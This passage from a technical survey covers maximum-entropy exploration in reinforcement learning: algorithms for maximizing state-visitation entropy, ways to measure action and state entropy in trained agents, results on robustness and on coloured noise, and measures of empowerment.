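For an objective with slopes no larger than $B$, Hazan and colleagues prove that about $\frac{10\beta}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{10B}{\varepsilon}$ rounds bring the mixture within $\varepsilon$ of the best value. The number of states does not appear in this formula, but it affects the result for entropy. Entropy's slope becomes infinitely steep as a probability approaches zero, so entropy has to be smoothed, and the smoothing constant $\sigma$ must shrink as the number of states grows. With three states and an error of 0.1 nats, the formula gives about 564,000 rounds. One round was enough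 on the line, so the number of rounds needed in practice can be far smaller than the guarantee.

If the transition rule is unknown, the planner also has to learn it. It gives the maximum reward to any state in which it has not yet tried every action often enough, so the agent goes there to collect data. For $S$ states and $A$ actions, the total number of runs is of order

$$\frac{S^2A}{\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{S^3}{\varepsilon^6}$$

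ignoring logarithmic factors. This is polynomial, so the method avoids the exponential delay that the uniform-random policy suffers on the reset chain. But halving the error can multiply the required number of runs by up to 64.

### Experiments with a car, a pendulum and an ant

Hazan and colleagues tested the method in three simulated environments and described the tests as preliminary. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley. They divided its two state variables into a 10-by-9 grid and the two in Pendulum into an 8-by-8 grid. The third environment, Ant, simulates a four-legged robot with 29 state variables. They kept the two variables for its position on the ground and compressed the other 27 into five with a random projection.

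In these tests the planner minimized a related quantity, the divergence from the uniform distribution to $d$, which makes the reward for a state proportional to $1/d(s)$. A state visited a hundredth as often as another gets 100 times the reward, whereas their logarithmic rewards would differ by only 4.6 nats. Hazan and colleagues expect this version to push harder towards even coverage.

For the car and the pendulum, the planner was a basic policy-gradient method that started each round from the previous policy. For Ant it was soft actor-critic, so an algorithm that maximizes action entropy was used inside one that maximizes state entropy. The action-entropy bonus helped the planner search for reward, while the reward, recomputed each round from the visit counts, steered the robot toward states it had rarely visited.

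In all three environments, the entropy of visited states rose over the rounds and exceeded that of an agent acting at random. In 20 repetitions on Ant, the number of different ground positions reached in a fixed time also grew as the mixture gained policies. Random action was the only baseline, so the tests do not show how much of the gain came from the mixture and how much from rewarding novelty at all.

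The Ant estimates are also coarse. The bins make about 194 million cells, but each estimate used 100,000 steps, so it could reach at most 0.05% of them. The count of ground positions is easier to trust because its grid has only 256 cells.

### Turning the search into a game

Zahavy and colleagues recast the method as a game between two players. One sets the reward based on all the visits so far, and the other looks for a policy that maximizes it. The average of the visitation distributions converges to the best one if both players learn well enough over time. The policy player can be a standard learning algorithm that improves a little in each round, instead of one that solves each reward problem from scratch.

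Tiapkin and colleagues use a game that suits entropy better. A forecaster predicts which state-action pairs the agent will visit, and a sampler chooses a policy to surprise the forecaster. If the forecaster assigns probability $\bar d_t(s,a)$ to a pair at step $t$, the sampler earns $\log\frac{1}{\bar d_t(s,a)}$ for visiting it. The forecaster's best prediction is the true distribution, which leaves an average surprise equal to its entropy. The value of the game is therefore the highest achievable entropy:

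$$\max_{d}\sum_t H(d_t) = \max_{d}\min_{\bar d}\sum_{t,s,a} d_t(s,a)\log\frac{1}{\bar d_t(s,a)}$$

In their algorithm, EntGame, the forecaster's prediction is proportional to the number of past visits plus one. Adding one keeps every reward finite, so the entropy needs no separate smoothing. The sampler plans with these rewards plus a bonus for actions whose results are still uncertain. It then makes a single run, which updates the counts for the next round. EntGame needs less data mainly because Hazan and colleagues use many runs in every round to estimate the visits accurately. Its output is again a mixture, with equal weight on the policies from all rounds.

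A second version, RegEntGame, adds action entropy to the sampler's objective. The target here is state-action entropy, which already includes action entropy, so the addition does not bias the result. The sampler's reward is the surprise $\log(1/\bar d_t(s))$ of the state plus the entropy of its action distribution in that state. The action entropy term makes the best policy change smoothly with the estimated transition rule, so small errors in that estimate affect the policy less.

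Tiapkin and colleagues maximize trajectory entropy without a game, because the soft Bellman equation, with the environment noise as a reward, gives the best policy directly. The table shows how many runs of $T$ steps each method needs for an error of $\varepsilon$, ignoring constants and logarithms. Tiapkin and colleagues translated the earlier results into this setting. In the second row, $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure.

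| Method | Entropy | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Hazan and colleagues | Visitation | $T^4S^2A/\varepsilon^3 + S^3/\varepsilon^6$ |
| Zahavy and colleagues | Visitation | $T^4S^2A/(\delta^2\varepsilon^2) + T^3S/\varepsilon^3$ |
| EntGame | Visitation | $T^4S^2A/\varepsilon^2 + TSA/\varepsilon$ |
| RegEntGame | Visitation | $T^2SA/\varepsilon^2 + T^8S^4A/\varepsilon$ |
| UCBVI-Ent | Trajectory | $T^3SA/\varepsilon^2 + T^3S^2A/\varepsilon$ |
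| RL-Explore-Ent | Trajectory | $T^8S^4A/\varepsilon$ |

For very small errors, trajectory entropy looks easier to maximize. Reducing the error tenfold requires ten times as many runs with RL-Explore-Ent, but a hundred times as many with the best method for visitation entropy. In practice, the other factors in the bounds matter more. With 31 states and runs of 20 steps, the size of Tiapkin and colleagues' chain experiment, the bound for RL-Explore-Ent is lower than the one for UCBVI-Ent only if $\varepsilon$ is below about $10^{-11}$. These are also upper bounds, and Tiapkin and colleagues conjecture that visitation entropy can reach the faster rate too. The table is therefore weak evidence that one goal is inherently harder than the other.

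An agent's coverage of the states doesn't reliably show which objective it was trained on. In their chain experiment, the policy that UCBVI-Ent learned for trajectory entropy visited the states more evenly than the optimal policy for that objective, which picks actions almost uniformly at random. They attribute the difference to the algorithm's bonuses for rarely tried actions.

### Rewards based on future visits

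The methods described so far need new runs whenever the policy changes, because old data show which states earlier policies visited. Bolland and colleagues avoid this by rewarding an action according to the variety of states that will follow it. Let $d(\bar s \mid s,a)$ be the discounted share of future time that the agent will spend in state $\bar s$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. If the target distribution is uniform, the bonus for the action is the entropy of $d(\cdot \mid s,a)$.

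The distribution satisfies a recursion much like the Bellman equation:

$$d(\bar s \mid s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,P(\bar s \mid s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\left[d(\bar s \mid s',a')\right]$$

The first term covers the next step, and the second covers all later steps. Bolland and colleagues prove that each application of the recursion shrinks the error by a factor of $\gamma$, so repeating it converges from any initial guess. An agent can learn the distribution from stored transitions, as it would learn a value function.

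Unlike state-visitation entropy, this objective favors coverage within a run because it rewards the variety of future states. The coin-tosser in the two-room example has a visitation entropy of 1 bit, but once it is in room A it stays there, so its bonus is zero. The agent that changes room at every step has a future split 53% to 47% between the rooms with $\gamma = 0.9$, which gives a bonus of 0.998 bits.

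Bolland and colleagues compared their method with soft actor-critic and with an agent that maximizes the entropy of the discounted visitation distribution. Each environment was a small grid with walls and one rewarded goal, where the agent could turn left, turn right, move forward or stand still. Without the goal's reward, the agent that maximized visitation entropy covered positions most evenly in most grids. Their method was a close second. Soft actor-critic did poorly, as one would expect, since its best policy in that case is to act at random.

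The new method's exploration policies nonetheless reached the goal more often. Small differences in visitation entropy came with large differences in reward, possibly because the new method covers more positions in each run. When the agents also received the goal's reward, the new method did at least as well as soft actor-critic in every grid. In the two largest grids with a wall to cross, soft actor-critic never learned to reach the goal. Directly maximizing visitation entropy worked best in one of the grids. The methods' bonuses differ in scale but had the same weight, so the rankings with reward are less reliable than those without.

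The practical algorithm also omits the correction for data from older policies, so its estimates partly reflect what those policies did. Using a small, frequently refreshed replay buffer reduces this error. Learning became unstable for $\gamma$ close to 1, which is a drawback if the aim is to cover distant states.

### Solving for the visits without runs

Adamczyk and colleagues compute an exploration policy from the transition rule, without any runs. Their algorithm, EVE (for "EigenVector-based Exploration"), aims to maximize the long-run entropy of state-action pairs and gives each pair a reward of $-\log d(s,a)$.

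They first add a penalty for the divergence of the policy from a reference policy $\pi_0$, usually uniform at the start. In a deterministic environment, the solution of the penalized problem then comes from two eigenvectors of a matrix, meaning vectors that the matrix only rescales. One eigenvector, $u$, looks forward and determines the policy. The other, $v$, looks backward, and the product $u(s,a)\,v(s,a)$ is the policy's visitation distribution. Setting the reward to $-\log(uv)$ makes it agree with the visits it produces, and eliminating $v$ leaves one update to repeat. With a penalty weight of 1, it is

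$$u(s,a) \leftarrow \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{s',a'} P_0(s',a' \mid s,a)\,u(s',a')}{\sum_{\bar s,\bar a} P_0(s,a \mid \bar s,\bar a)\,/\,u(\bar s,\bar a)}}$$

where $P_0(s',a' \mid s,a) = P(s' \mid s,a)\,\pi_0(a' \mid s')$. The numerator is large if the pair leads to other valuable pairs. The denominator is large if many pairs lead to this one, which lowers its value because the agent will end up there anyway. The policy is then $\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_0(a \mid s)\,u(s,a)$.

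The reset chain with only two states illustrates the update. Three of the four state-action pairs lead to state 1. If $u = 1$ everywhere at the start, the first update gives 0.82 for both actions in state 1 and 1.41 for both in state 2. The second update gives 1.04 for "forward" in state 1 and 0.79 for "reset". Once the values converge, the agent moves forward from state 1 about 55% of the time.

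This is still too random for the stated goal. With a uniform reference, the penalty amounts to a bonus for action entropy, which state-action entropy already includes, so the update maximizes state-visitation entropy plus twice the action entropy. To remove the extra action entropy, Adamczyk and colleagues take the resulting policy as the new reference, solve again, and repeat. They call this posterior policy iteration and prove that the state-action entropy never falls from one round to the next. When the policy and its reference are the same, the penalty is zero. In the two-state chain, the agent then moves forward from state 1 about 59% of the time.

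The convergence proof for the update assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the environment is aperiodic, meaning that returns to a state don't follow a fixed cycle. The three-state line fails the second condition because the agent is at B on every other step. The method also needs the transitions both into and out of each pair. The current version handles only deterministic environments, though Adamczyk and colleagues say that an extra loop would extend it to stochastic ones.

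On a grid with a cliff that sends the agent back to the start, EVE came close to the maximum possible entropy. It reached a higher value in fewer iterations than the algorithm of Hazan and colleagues and several methods that recompute the reward from the visits. The agent had to act far from randomly to steer away from the cliff. Each iteration is one sweep over a known table of transitions, so the result measures computing effort and gives little indication of how much experience an agent would need in an unknown environment.

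### Choosing an average

A discounted average suits an agent that restarts often, and a long-run average suits one that keeps going. If the agent gets only one run, the objective should be single-run entropy, and a better optimizer for the visitation distribution will not ensure that it is high. In the example of Viteri and colleagues, agents that pick a random state and stay there already maximize the entropy of the visitation distribution exactly.

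A designer also has to decide how much the rarest states should count. Gu, Mitra and Javidi (2026), in *From Relative Entropy to Minimax*, define a family of objectives whose slope, used as the reward for a state-action pair, is $(\mu/d)^\rho$, where $\mu$ is the importance of the pair and $d$ is its share of visits. A pair with a tenth of the visits of an equally important one gets 10 times the reward when $\rho = 1$ and 1,000 times the reward when $\rho = 3$. As $\rho$ grows, the objective comes closer to depending only on the worst-covered pair. High values suit a safety test in which missing a single state could matter, but they can draw the agent into states that are very hard to reach.

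### States or state-action pairs

State-action entropy is the better target if the agent is collecting data to learn the transition rule, because the agent needs to see the result of every action. This objective also gives more weight to states with more actions. In the fork example, with a one-action corridor and a four-action room, state entropy after the first move is highest if the agent enters each half the time, while state-action entropy is highest if it enters the room 80% of the time. If many actions are redundant, maximizing state-action entropy rewards the agent for trying the duplicates.

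### A mixture or a single policy

A mixture is easy to optimize but requires storing every policy in it. It suits a team of agents, which can follow different policies at the same time. *Enhancing Diversity in Parallel Agents* (2025) proves that, under assumptions similar to those of Hazan and colleagues, spreading the conditional gradient method over $N$ agents speeds up convergence by a factor of $N$.

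A single agent can follow the policies one after another. On the line, going left for 100 steps and then right for 100 covers all three states in one run. The algorithm of Gu and colleagues does this, following each new policy for longer than the last and computing the next reward from the agent's actual visit counts.

In a small environment, the matching formula $\pi'(a \mid s) = d(s,a)/d(s)$ can also turn a discounted mixture into one stationary policy. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026) point out in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* that this is harder with neural networks, and that averaging the networks' parameters does not achieve the same result. Even averaging the action probabilities loses entropy in the six-state example.

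The alternative is to train one policy from the beginning. MEPOL, the algorithm in *Task-Agnostic Exploration via Policy Gradient of a Non-Parametric State Entropy Estimate* (2020), adjusts a single network to raise an estimate of state entropy. Wolf and colleagues do something similar for state-action entropy, with limits on cost or on the distance from an expert's behavior. In each round they estimate the policy's visits, use the slope of the objective as a temporary reward, and take one small policy-gradient step. They prove that the last policy comes close to the global optimum in finite environments, although the objective is not concave in the policy. One supporting result assumes that the environment can start in any state, so it does not apply when the start is fixed.

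### Keeping a small bonus for random actions

An entropy bonus can stabilize training, and Bolland and colleagues credit it with making the objective smoother and the resulting policies more robust. Its cost in coverage has a simple limit. Suppose an agent maximizes $H(d)$ plus $\alpha$ times its action entropy, with at most $A$ actions in each state. The best policy for coverage alone was also available to it, and the bonus is worth at most $\alpha\log A$, so

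$$H(d) \ge \max_{d'} H(d') - \alpha\log A$$

With four actions and $\alpha = 0.05$, the agent loses at most 0.1 bits of state-visitation entropy. State-action entropy corresponds to $\alpha = 1$, where the loss can be at most 2 bits. The actual loss may be much smaller. In the two-state chain, maximizing state-action entropy gives 0.95 bits over states, compared with a maximum of 1. A designer who wants the maximum state-visitation entropy can lower $\alpha$ towards zero during training, or keep updating the reference policy as EVE does.

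## How to measure both entropies in trained agents, and what experiments found

A trained agent can fall short of its objective, and many exploration papers report only the agent's reward. Anyone who wants to know how randomly an agent acts and how widely it travels has to measure the two entropies separately.

### A measurement protocol

1. Freeze the policy and collect new runs, with the starting states and run length that the agent will have in use. Stored training data would mix in the behaviour of earlier policies.
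2. Log the action entropy, which is the average of $-\log\pi(a \mid s)$ over the actions the agent takes in these runs.
3. Choose one set of state features, such as position on the ground, and use it for every agent.
4. Compute the state-visitation entropy of all the runs pooled together. Then compute the entropy of each run's visits separately and average the results.
5. Repeat all of this for the uniform-random policy.
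6. Report the number and length of the runs, the weighting of time steps, and the number of agents trained from different random seeds.

The logged action entropy should describe the actions the agent carries out. Soft actor-critic squeezes its Gaussian samples into the permitted range, so a very wide Gaussian puts most actions close to the limits, and widening it further makes the executed actions less varied. If the agent has memory, or if its noise carries over between steps, the probability inside the logarithm should account for that.

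Agents need to be compared on the same features, measured on the same scale. Suppose one agent spreads its visits evenly over 1 metre of a line and another over 10 metres. Their entropies differ by $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits, but rescaling each agent's data by its own standard deviation removes the difference.

A pooled entropy higher than the single-run entropy can mean that individual runs specialize, but short runs also produce this gap. An agent that picks one of 256 cells at random at every step has a pooled entropy close to 8 bits. In a run of 100 steps it can visit at most 100 cells, and its single-run entropy averages about 6.3 bits. To allow for this, the assessor can draw 100 visits at random from the pooled data and compute their entropy. If the single-run value is well below that figure, individual runs cover less than the pooled data suggest.

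The random baseline matters most for continuous states, where an entropy value is hard to interpret on its own. It also helps avoid crediting training for entropy that a random policy would reach anyway. On the ring of 1,000 positions, for example, the uniform-random policy already has the highest possible long-run state-visitation entropy.

### Estimating entropy from nearest neighbours

In a small grid, an assessor can count the visits to each cell. With continuous states, the agent almost never visits exactly the same state twice, so a common alternative is to measure how far apart the visited states are. Treat each of $n$ visited states as a point with $D$ coordinates, and let $r_i$ be the distance from point $i$ to its $k$th nearest neighbour. A ball of that radius holds about $k$ of the $n$ points, and its volume is proportional to $r_i^D$. The density near the point is therefore roughly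 proportional to $k/(n\,r_i^D)$. Entropy is the average of minus the logarithm of the density, so

$$\hat H = \frac{D}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log r_i + \text{constant}$$

In two dimensions, doubling every distance adds 2 bits to the entropy estimate. The constant depends on $n$, $k$ and $D$, so these must be the same for every agent compared.

The estimate of state entropy quickly gets worse as the number of dimensions, $D$, grows. Under smoothness assumptions, Ashlag and colleagues give an error proportional to $n^{-1/D}$, where $n$ is the number of runs and each run contributes one state. The errors in action entropy and average reward are proportional to $n^{-1/2}$. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many runs for action entropy but $2^D$ times as many for state entropy, which is 4 in two dimensions and 1,024 in ten. Choosing a few relevant features makes the state entropy estimate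 more accurate as well as easier to interpret.

### More random actions, measured both ways

Few experiments report both entropies for the same agents. *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces*, by Nishimori and Parmas, is an exception. Their method makes policies more random without an entropy bonus. In each state, the policy proposes $M$ actions, and the objective counts only the one with the highest estimated value:

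$$J^M = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{m=1,\dots,M} Q(s,a_m)\right]$$

With $M = 1$ this is ordinary reinforcement learning. A deterministic policy is still optimal for any $M$, but with $M > 1$ the objective can favour randomness while the policy is still learning.

Suppose the reward for an action $a$ is $-a^2$, so the best action is 0, and the policy draws from a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation $\sigma$. With one try, the expected reward is $-1-\sigma^2$, so randomness only lowers it. With two tries and a small $\sigma$, the better action is on average $0.56\sigma$ closer to zero than the mean, which raises the expected reward to about $-1 + 1.13\sigma$. Nishimori and Parmas prove that more randomness raises the expected reward in general when there is more than one try ($M > 1$), the average action is off target, $\sigma$ is small enough and the reward function is smooth.

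They trained agents on seven simulated robot tasks, with ten seeds each. In six tasks, $M > 1$ gave higher action entropy than $M = 1$, though still lower than soft actor-critic with automatic tuning. Rewards were comparable to those of soft actor-critic. In the seventh task, HumanoidStandup, larger values of $M$ made the Gaussian much wider but also pushed the actions towards their limits, so the entropy of the actual actions hardly changed.

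For three of the tasks, they also measured the entropy of visited states. They ran each trained policy in 64 fresh environments, pooled 50,500 states per seed, put all agents on a common scale, and estimated the entropy using nearest neighbours with $k = 4$. The table gives averages and standard errors over five seeds. Values are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Soft actor-critic | Retry, $M = 1$ | Retry, $M = 2$ | Retry, $M = 4$ |
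|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 21.8 ± 0.6 | 24.4 ± 0.3 | 24.3 ± 0.8 | 21.6 ± 0.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 10.8 ± 0.8 | −11.3 ± 6.3 | 4.8 ± 1.7 | 8.4 ± 1.0 |
| Hopper | 2.5 ± 0.4 | −1.7 ± 1.9 | 0.6 ± 1.0 | −3.5 ± 3.7 |

The method did not consistently improve on soft actor-critic, and larger values of $M$ did not consistently raise the entropy of visited states. In HalfCheetah, increasing $M$ from 1 to 4 raised both entropies. In Ant, the same change raised action entropy but lowered the entropy of visited states.

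These measurements follow most of the protocol above, but they pool all runs and have no random baseline, so they don't show how varied a single run was or whether any agent covered more states than random actions would. The states are full observations of the robot, mostly joint angles and velocities, so a high value reflects varied postures and movements more than how much ground the robot covered.

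Nishimori and Parmas also tried a sparse-reward task in which a robot arm earns a point for each step its fingertip spends very close to a target. Uniformly random actions scored 0.15 out of a possible 50 points, soft actor-critic scored 29.2, and the retry method scored between 27.9 and 32.4, depending on $M$. Both methods found the target often enough to learn, so the task was too easy to show a difference between them.

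### Noise that lasts longer than one step

Soft actor-critic draws fresh noise at every step, and much of it cancels out. Noise that persists for several steps can carry an agent further. Suppose each action moves an agent along a line by a random amount with mean 0 and variance 1. With independent noise, the standard deviation of its position after 10,000 steps is 100, as in the random walk. If each move is instead 99% of the previous one plus enough fresh noise to keep the variance at 1, the standard deviation is about 1,400.

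The persistent noise also has lower action entropy. The part of each move that doesn't depend on the previous one has a variance of only about 0.02, so given the previous move, each new move has about 2.8 bits less entropy than an independent one. A measurement that ignored the dependence between steps would give the same action entropy for both agents, although the one with persistent noise spreads 14 times as far.

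Researchers describe such noise by colour. White noise is independent from step to step, red noise changes slowly, and pink noise is in between. Hollenstein, Auddy and colleagues (2022), in *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared white noise with Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise, which is close to red. In MountainCar, the task with the underpowered car, they tuned the two noises to earn similar rewards when each controlled the car alone. Agents that explored with the same Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise during training learned the task, while agents that explored with the white noise failed.

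Hollenstein and colleagues also measured state coverage in six environments while varying the strength of the noise. Stronger noise generally increased coverage, but in most of these environments, higher coverage went with worse final performance. They conclude that local exploration is often enough. Stronger noise also disrupted the agent's actions directly, so the result does not show that higher coverage itself reduced performance. Reducing the noise as training progressed generally improved performance.

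Eberhard, Hollenstein and colleagues (2023) found in *Pink Noise Is All You Need* that pink noise clearly outperformed white noise, Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise and other alternatives across a wide range of environments, and recommended it as the default. *Colored Noise in PPO* found that correlated noise also helped PPO, which learns only from runs of its latest policy. *A Temporally Correlated Latent Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that the best setting there was halfway between white and pink. *Infant Spontaneous Movement Noise Improves Exploration in Deep RL* (2026) examined coverage directly, using random paths on a plane. Paths driven by white noise stayed too close to the centre, but the best colour depended on how much exploration the task required.

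Even with persistent noise, coverage depends on the agent's dynamics. If the agent has little control over sideways movement, as in the test by Berrueta and colleagues, noise of any colour will move it less in that direction. Their method, maximum diffusion reinforcement learning, links coverage to controllability, which is how strongly the agent's actions can influence each part of its state.

### Early tests of a bonus for visited states

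Two papers from 2019 added a bonus for state entropy to ordinary learning from reward and compared it with the usual bonus for action entropy. In *Entropy Regularization with Discounted Future State Distribution in Policy Gradient Methods*, Islam, Bacon and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to estimate the discounted visitation distribution. They tested agents in grids where reaching the goal meant passing through narrow gaps in walls. After 1,000 training steps, maps of the agents' visits showed wider coverage with the state bonus than with the action bonus.

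The state bonus did not significantly improve results in one small environment where different states looked the same to the agent. Islam and colleagues also point out that the bonus can conflict with tasks that have a goal, because the best policy may be to go to the goal and stay there, which gives the lowest possible long-run state entropy.

The companion paper, *Marginalized State Distribution Entropy Regularization in Policy Optimization*, uses the per-step state distribution. In a grid of three rooms connected by small doors, the agent with the action bonus barely left the first room, while the agent with the state bonus reached the goal in the third. In FrozenLake, a grid small enough for exact calculation, the agent learned faster with both bonuses than with either alone. The state bonus worked steadily over a wide range of weights but ended at a suboptimal solution, while the action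 bonus found a good one only if its weight decreased on a hard-to-tune schedule. On simulated robots, where reward was plentiful, the gains over soft actor-critic were slight.

The bonus in the companion paper is only a rough proxy for state entropy. A network turns each state into a random code, and the bonus is the entropy of the code given the state. That entropy can rise without any change in where the agent goes, and the paper acknowledges that it may diverge from state entropy. The maps are better evidence because they show the visits directly, but they pool visits across runs, so they can't show how much each run covered.

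### Which changes each entropy protects against

Later methods mostly replaced these learned estimates with ones based on nearest-neighbour distances. Ashlag and colleagues call this a crucial advance and use such an estimate to study robustness, meaning how well an agent performs when its environment changes after training.

Their theory treats the change as the work of an adversary who lowers the reward within a budget $\varepsilon$. If $\Delta(s)$ is the cut in state $s$ and there are $S$ states, the adversary must satisfy

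$$\alpha\log\left(\frac1S\sum_s e^{\Delta(s)/\alpha}\right) \le \varepsilon$$

For any policy, the worst expected reward under this limit is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \varepsilon - \alpha\left(\log S - H(d)\right)$$

An agent that maximizes reward plus $\alpha H(d)$ therefore also maximizes its reward under the worst allowed change to the reward function. The adversary does the most damage by cutting the reward in each state by $\varepsilon + \alpha\log(S\,d(s))$, so the reward falls most in the states the agent visits most often. If the agent visits all states equally often, the reward in every state falls by $\varepsilon$.

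The usual entropy bonus protects against a different adversary. With $A$ actions in each state, the last term becomes $\alpha(\log A - \text{action entropy})$, and the worst cut depends on $\pi(a \mid s)$ instead of $d(s)$. This adversary uses local information about which action the agent favours in a given state, while the first uses global information about where the agent spends its time. The night guard who stays in the office with the radio is protected from the local adversary but has no protection from the global one.

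The weight $\alpha$ determines how concentrated the cuts can be. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, no state may lose more than $\varepsilon$. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, only the average cut has to stay within $\varepsilon$. With 64 states and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the adversary can then cut 6.4 from a single state.

For changes to the transition rule, such as a blocked path, Ashlag and colleagues prove only a lower limit on the reward:

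$$\exp\left(\mathbb{E}[\log r] + \alpha\left(H(d) - \log S\right) - \varepsilon\right)$$

Adding action entropy with the same weight weakens this guarantee, though the paper does not claim that the bound is tight. The guarantee also depends on the logarithm of the reward, so if the agent visits any state with zero reward, $\mathbb{E}[\log r]$ is minus infinity and the guarantee falls to zero. This happens in the paper's grid tests, where only the goal gives a reward, so the evidence about blocked paths there comes from the experiments.

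### Blocked paths, scattered obstacles and moved goals

Ashlag and colleagues trained three kinds of agent: one with no bonus, one with a bonus for action entropy, and one with bonuses for both entropies. For each kind, they used the largest bonus weights that lowered performance in the original environment by less than 5%. They trained every kind with 25 seeds and tested each policy in 200 runs.

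In MiniGrid, the agents learned to cross an empty 8-by-8 grid from one corner to the opposite one. In Pusher, a simulated robot arm learned to push a puck to a goal. State entropy was measured over the agent's position and direction in MiniGrid, and over the puck's position in Pusher.

| Change after training | Result |
|---|---|
| MiniGrid: a long wall in a random column | The agent with the state bonus did significantly better than both others |
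| MiniGrid: seven scattered cells blocked | Both bonuses helped, with a slight advantage for action entropy alone |
| MiniGrid: goal moved to a random cell | Action entropy helped, and adding state entropy helped more, especially for distant goals |
| Pusher: obstacle between the puck and the goal | The agent with the state bonus did substantially better than both others |

These results fit the theory. An agent with several routes may already have one that avoids a large obstacle, while scattered obstacles require only small detours, which random actions can provide.

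The agent with the state bonus also had an action bonus, so the main comparison can't separate their effects. In a follow-up test that can, Ashlag and colleagues took a policy trained with both bonuses and continued training it for 2 million steps with the state bonus alone. Its action entropy dropped considerably, but its reward, state entropy and robustness held up, so the robustness did not depend on keeping actions highly random. The action bonus still helped during training, because agents trained without it from the start learned unstably.

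### The number of runs behind each estimate

How much protection state entropy provided depended on how many runs went into each estimate during training. Ashlag and colleagues kept the total at 32 runs per update, divided them into groups, and computed the state bonus separately within each group. With small groups, the state bonus could leave the agent less robust than action entropy alone. At four runs per group, the confidence interval for the state bonus overlapped the average result for action entropy. Performance in the original environment barely changed, so a designer would notice the loss only by testing the agent under changed conditions.

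Part of the reason is the statistical error described above, and part is that an estimate from a single run rewards a different behaviour. In an example from Ashlag and colleagues, an agent moves through a 2-by-6 grid and earns a reward only at the goal. Maximizing the entropy of one run favours a deterministic policy that takes the longest possible route.

If the start and the goal are at the two ends of the top row, a winding route can visit all 12 cells once, for an entropy of 3.58 bits. Another agent chooses at the start between the 6-cell top row and an 8-cell detour along the bottom row. Its single-run entropy averages 2.79 bits, but its pooled entropy is 3.52 bits. With pooled runs, this agent can therefore reach the goal sooner and still get nearly all of the state bonus, whereas with single runs it gives up almost 0.8 bits compared with the winding route.

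If one of the middle cells in the top row becomes blocked, the agent on the winding route never reaches the goal, while the other agent still reaches it in half of its runs. Visiting every cell in each run is useful for inspecting the grid, but varying the route between runs protects against a blocked cell. The winding route scores highest on both measures, so high state entropy alone does not show that an agent has alternative routes.

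### What entropy bonuses cannot guarantee

Ashlag and colleagues also prove limits that apply to both entropies. No bonus that depends only on the policy and the original transition rule can exactly represent the worst case over changed transitions. To see why, suppose every state gives the same reward. Changing the transitions then doesn't affect the agent's reward, so the bonus would have to be zero for every policy.

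An entropy bonus can also make an agent's worst runs much worse. Suppose one action always returns 10, and another returns 20 nine times out of ten and −80 otherwise. Both return 10 on average, so an agent with an entropy bonus has a reason to take both. If it takes each half the time, 5% of its runs end at −80. The average over the worst 5% of runs is then −80, compared with 10 for an agent that always takes the first action. Ashlag and colleagues prove that this kind of loss can be arbitrarily large, whatever the weight of the bonus.

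### The price of randomness in precise tasks

Some tasks leave little room for random actions. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) begins with an agent that picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state and a positive one to a bad state. In the good state, the agent picks again and earns 1 if the second number is between −0.1 and 0.1, and −20 otherwise. In the bad state, it earns −1 whatever it does.

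With $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, soft actor-critic's objective makes the bad state more valuable. In the good state, the agent has to stay within an interval of length 0.2, where a uniform choice has an entropy of $\ln 0.2 \approx -1.61$ nats, so the soft value is $0.99 - 1.61 = -0.62$. In the bad state, it can use the whole range of length 2, which gives an entropy of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats and a soft value of $-0.99 + 0.69 = -0.30$. The optimal policy therefore goes to the bad state about 58% of the time. In the experiment, soft actor-critic settled on the middle of the wrong half, while PPO chose the correct half. By the same calculation, the good state becomes more valuable once $\alpha$ falls below 0.86.

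Better exploration or more data would not solve this problem, because the objective itself favours the wrong choice. Zhang and colleagues prove that one can add states to any environment with continuous actions so that the best policy for reward stays the same but the soft objective favours the worst one.

Further experiments compared soft actor-critic with PPO on several control tasks, using five seeds. Soft actor-critic did worse at steering a fast vehicle along a path, flying a quadrotor with realistic dynamics, and controlling a four-legged robot. In one state where the vehicle was about to leave its path, only a small range of actions would have brought it back. Estimates of reward alone were highest for actions in that range, but estimates that included future entropy were highest for actions that steered the vehicle further away.

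The two algorithms differ in more than their use of entropy, so this comparison alone doesn't establish the cause. A cleaner test modifies soft actor-critic to learn both kinds of estimate and rely on reward alone in states where the two differ greatly. This change improved its control of the vehicle and the quadrotor. Zhang and colleagues do not propose the modified version as a practical algorithm, because comparing the estimates across all actions is unrealistic with many action dimensions.

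The same distortion can also help. Soft actor-critic clearly outperformed PPO in Hopper, in balancing a two-part robot arm, and in a navigation task where the goal lay behind a wall. PPO got stuck in front of the wall, while soft actor-critic found a way around it. In Hopper, soft actor-critic had the robot lean forward at a point in training when the estimates of reward alone were higher for a more stable pose, and this risky move led to higher rewards.

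## Judging a claim that random action keeps options open

Some claim that an entropy bonus makes an agent keep its options open, because an agent that treats future action entropy as reward has a reason to stay where it can keep choosing. To judge this claim, a designer first has to define an option. Action entropy measures how unpredictably the agent chooses, while the standard measures of options track where its choices can lead or what they can achieve.

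### Three measures of options

The simplest measure of how many options are open is the size of the reachable set, the number of states the agent could get to within a given number of steps. On an infinite grid, an agent that can wait or move in four directions can reach 5 cells in one step, 13 in two and 61 in five.

A large reachable set does not guarantee control. If a strong wind blows the agent to a random neighbouring cell whatever it does, it can still end up in many places, but its actions make no difference. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, wanted a measure of control. They consider counting the available actions, as players of the board game Othello do when they try to keep many moves open. But different actions can have the same result, and one action can have different results. They therefore define empowerment as

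$$\text{empowerment}_n(s) = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_n)$$

Here $A^n$ is a sequence of $n$ actions, $S_n$ is the agent's sensor reading after the last action, and $I$ is mutual information. The maximum is over all probability distributions on action sequences. The agent fixes the whole sequence in advance so that a reaction isn't mistaken for control. If the agent could react to the wind, its actions would carry information about its position even if they had no influence on that position.

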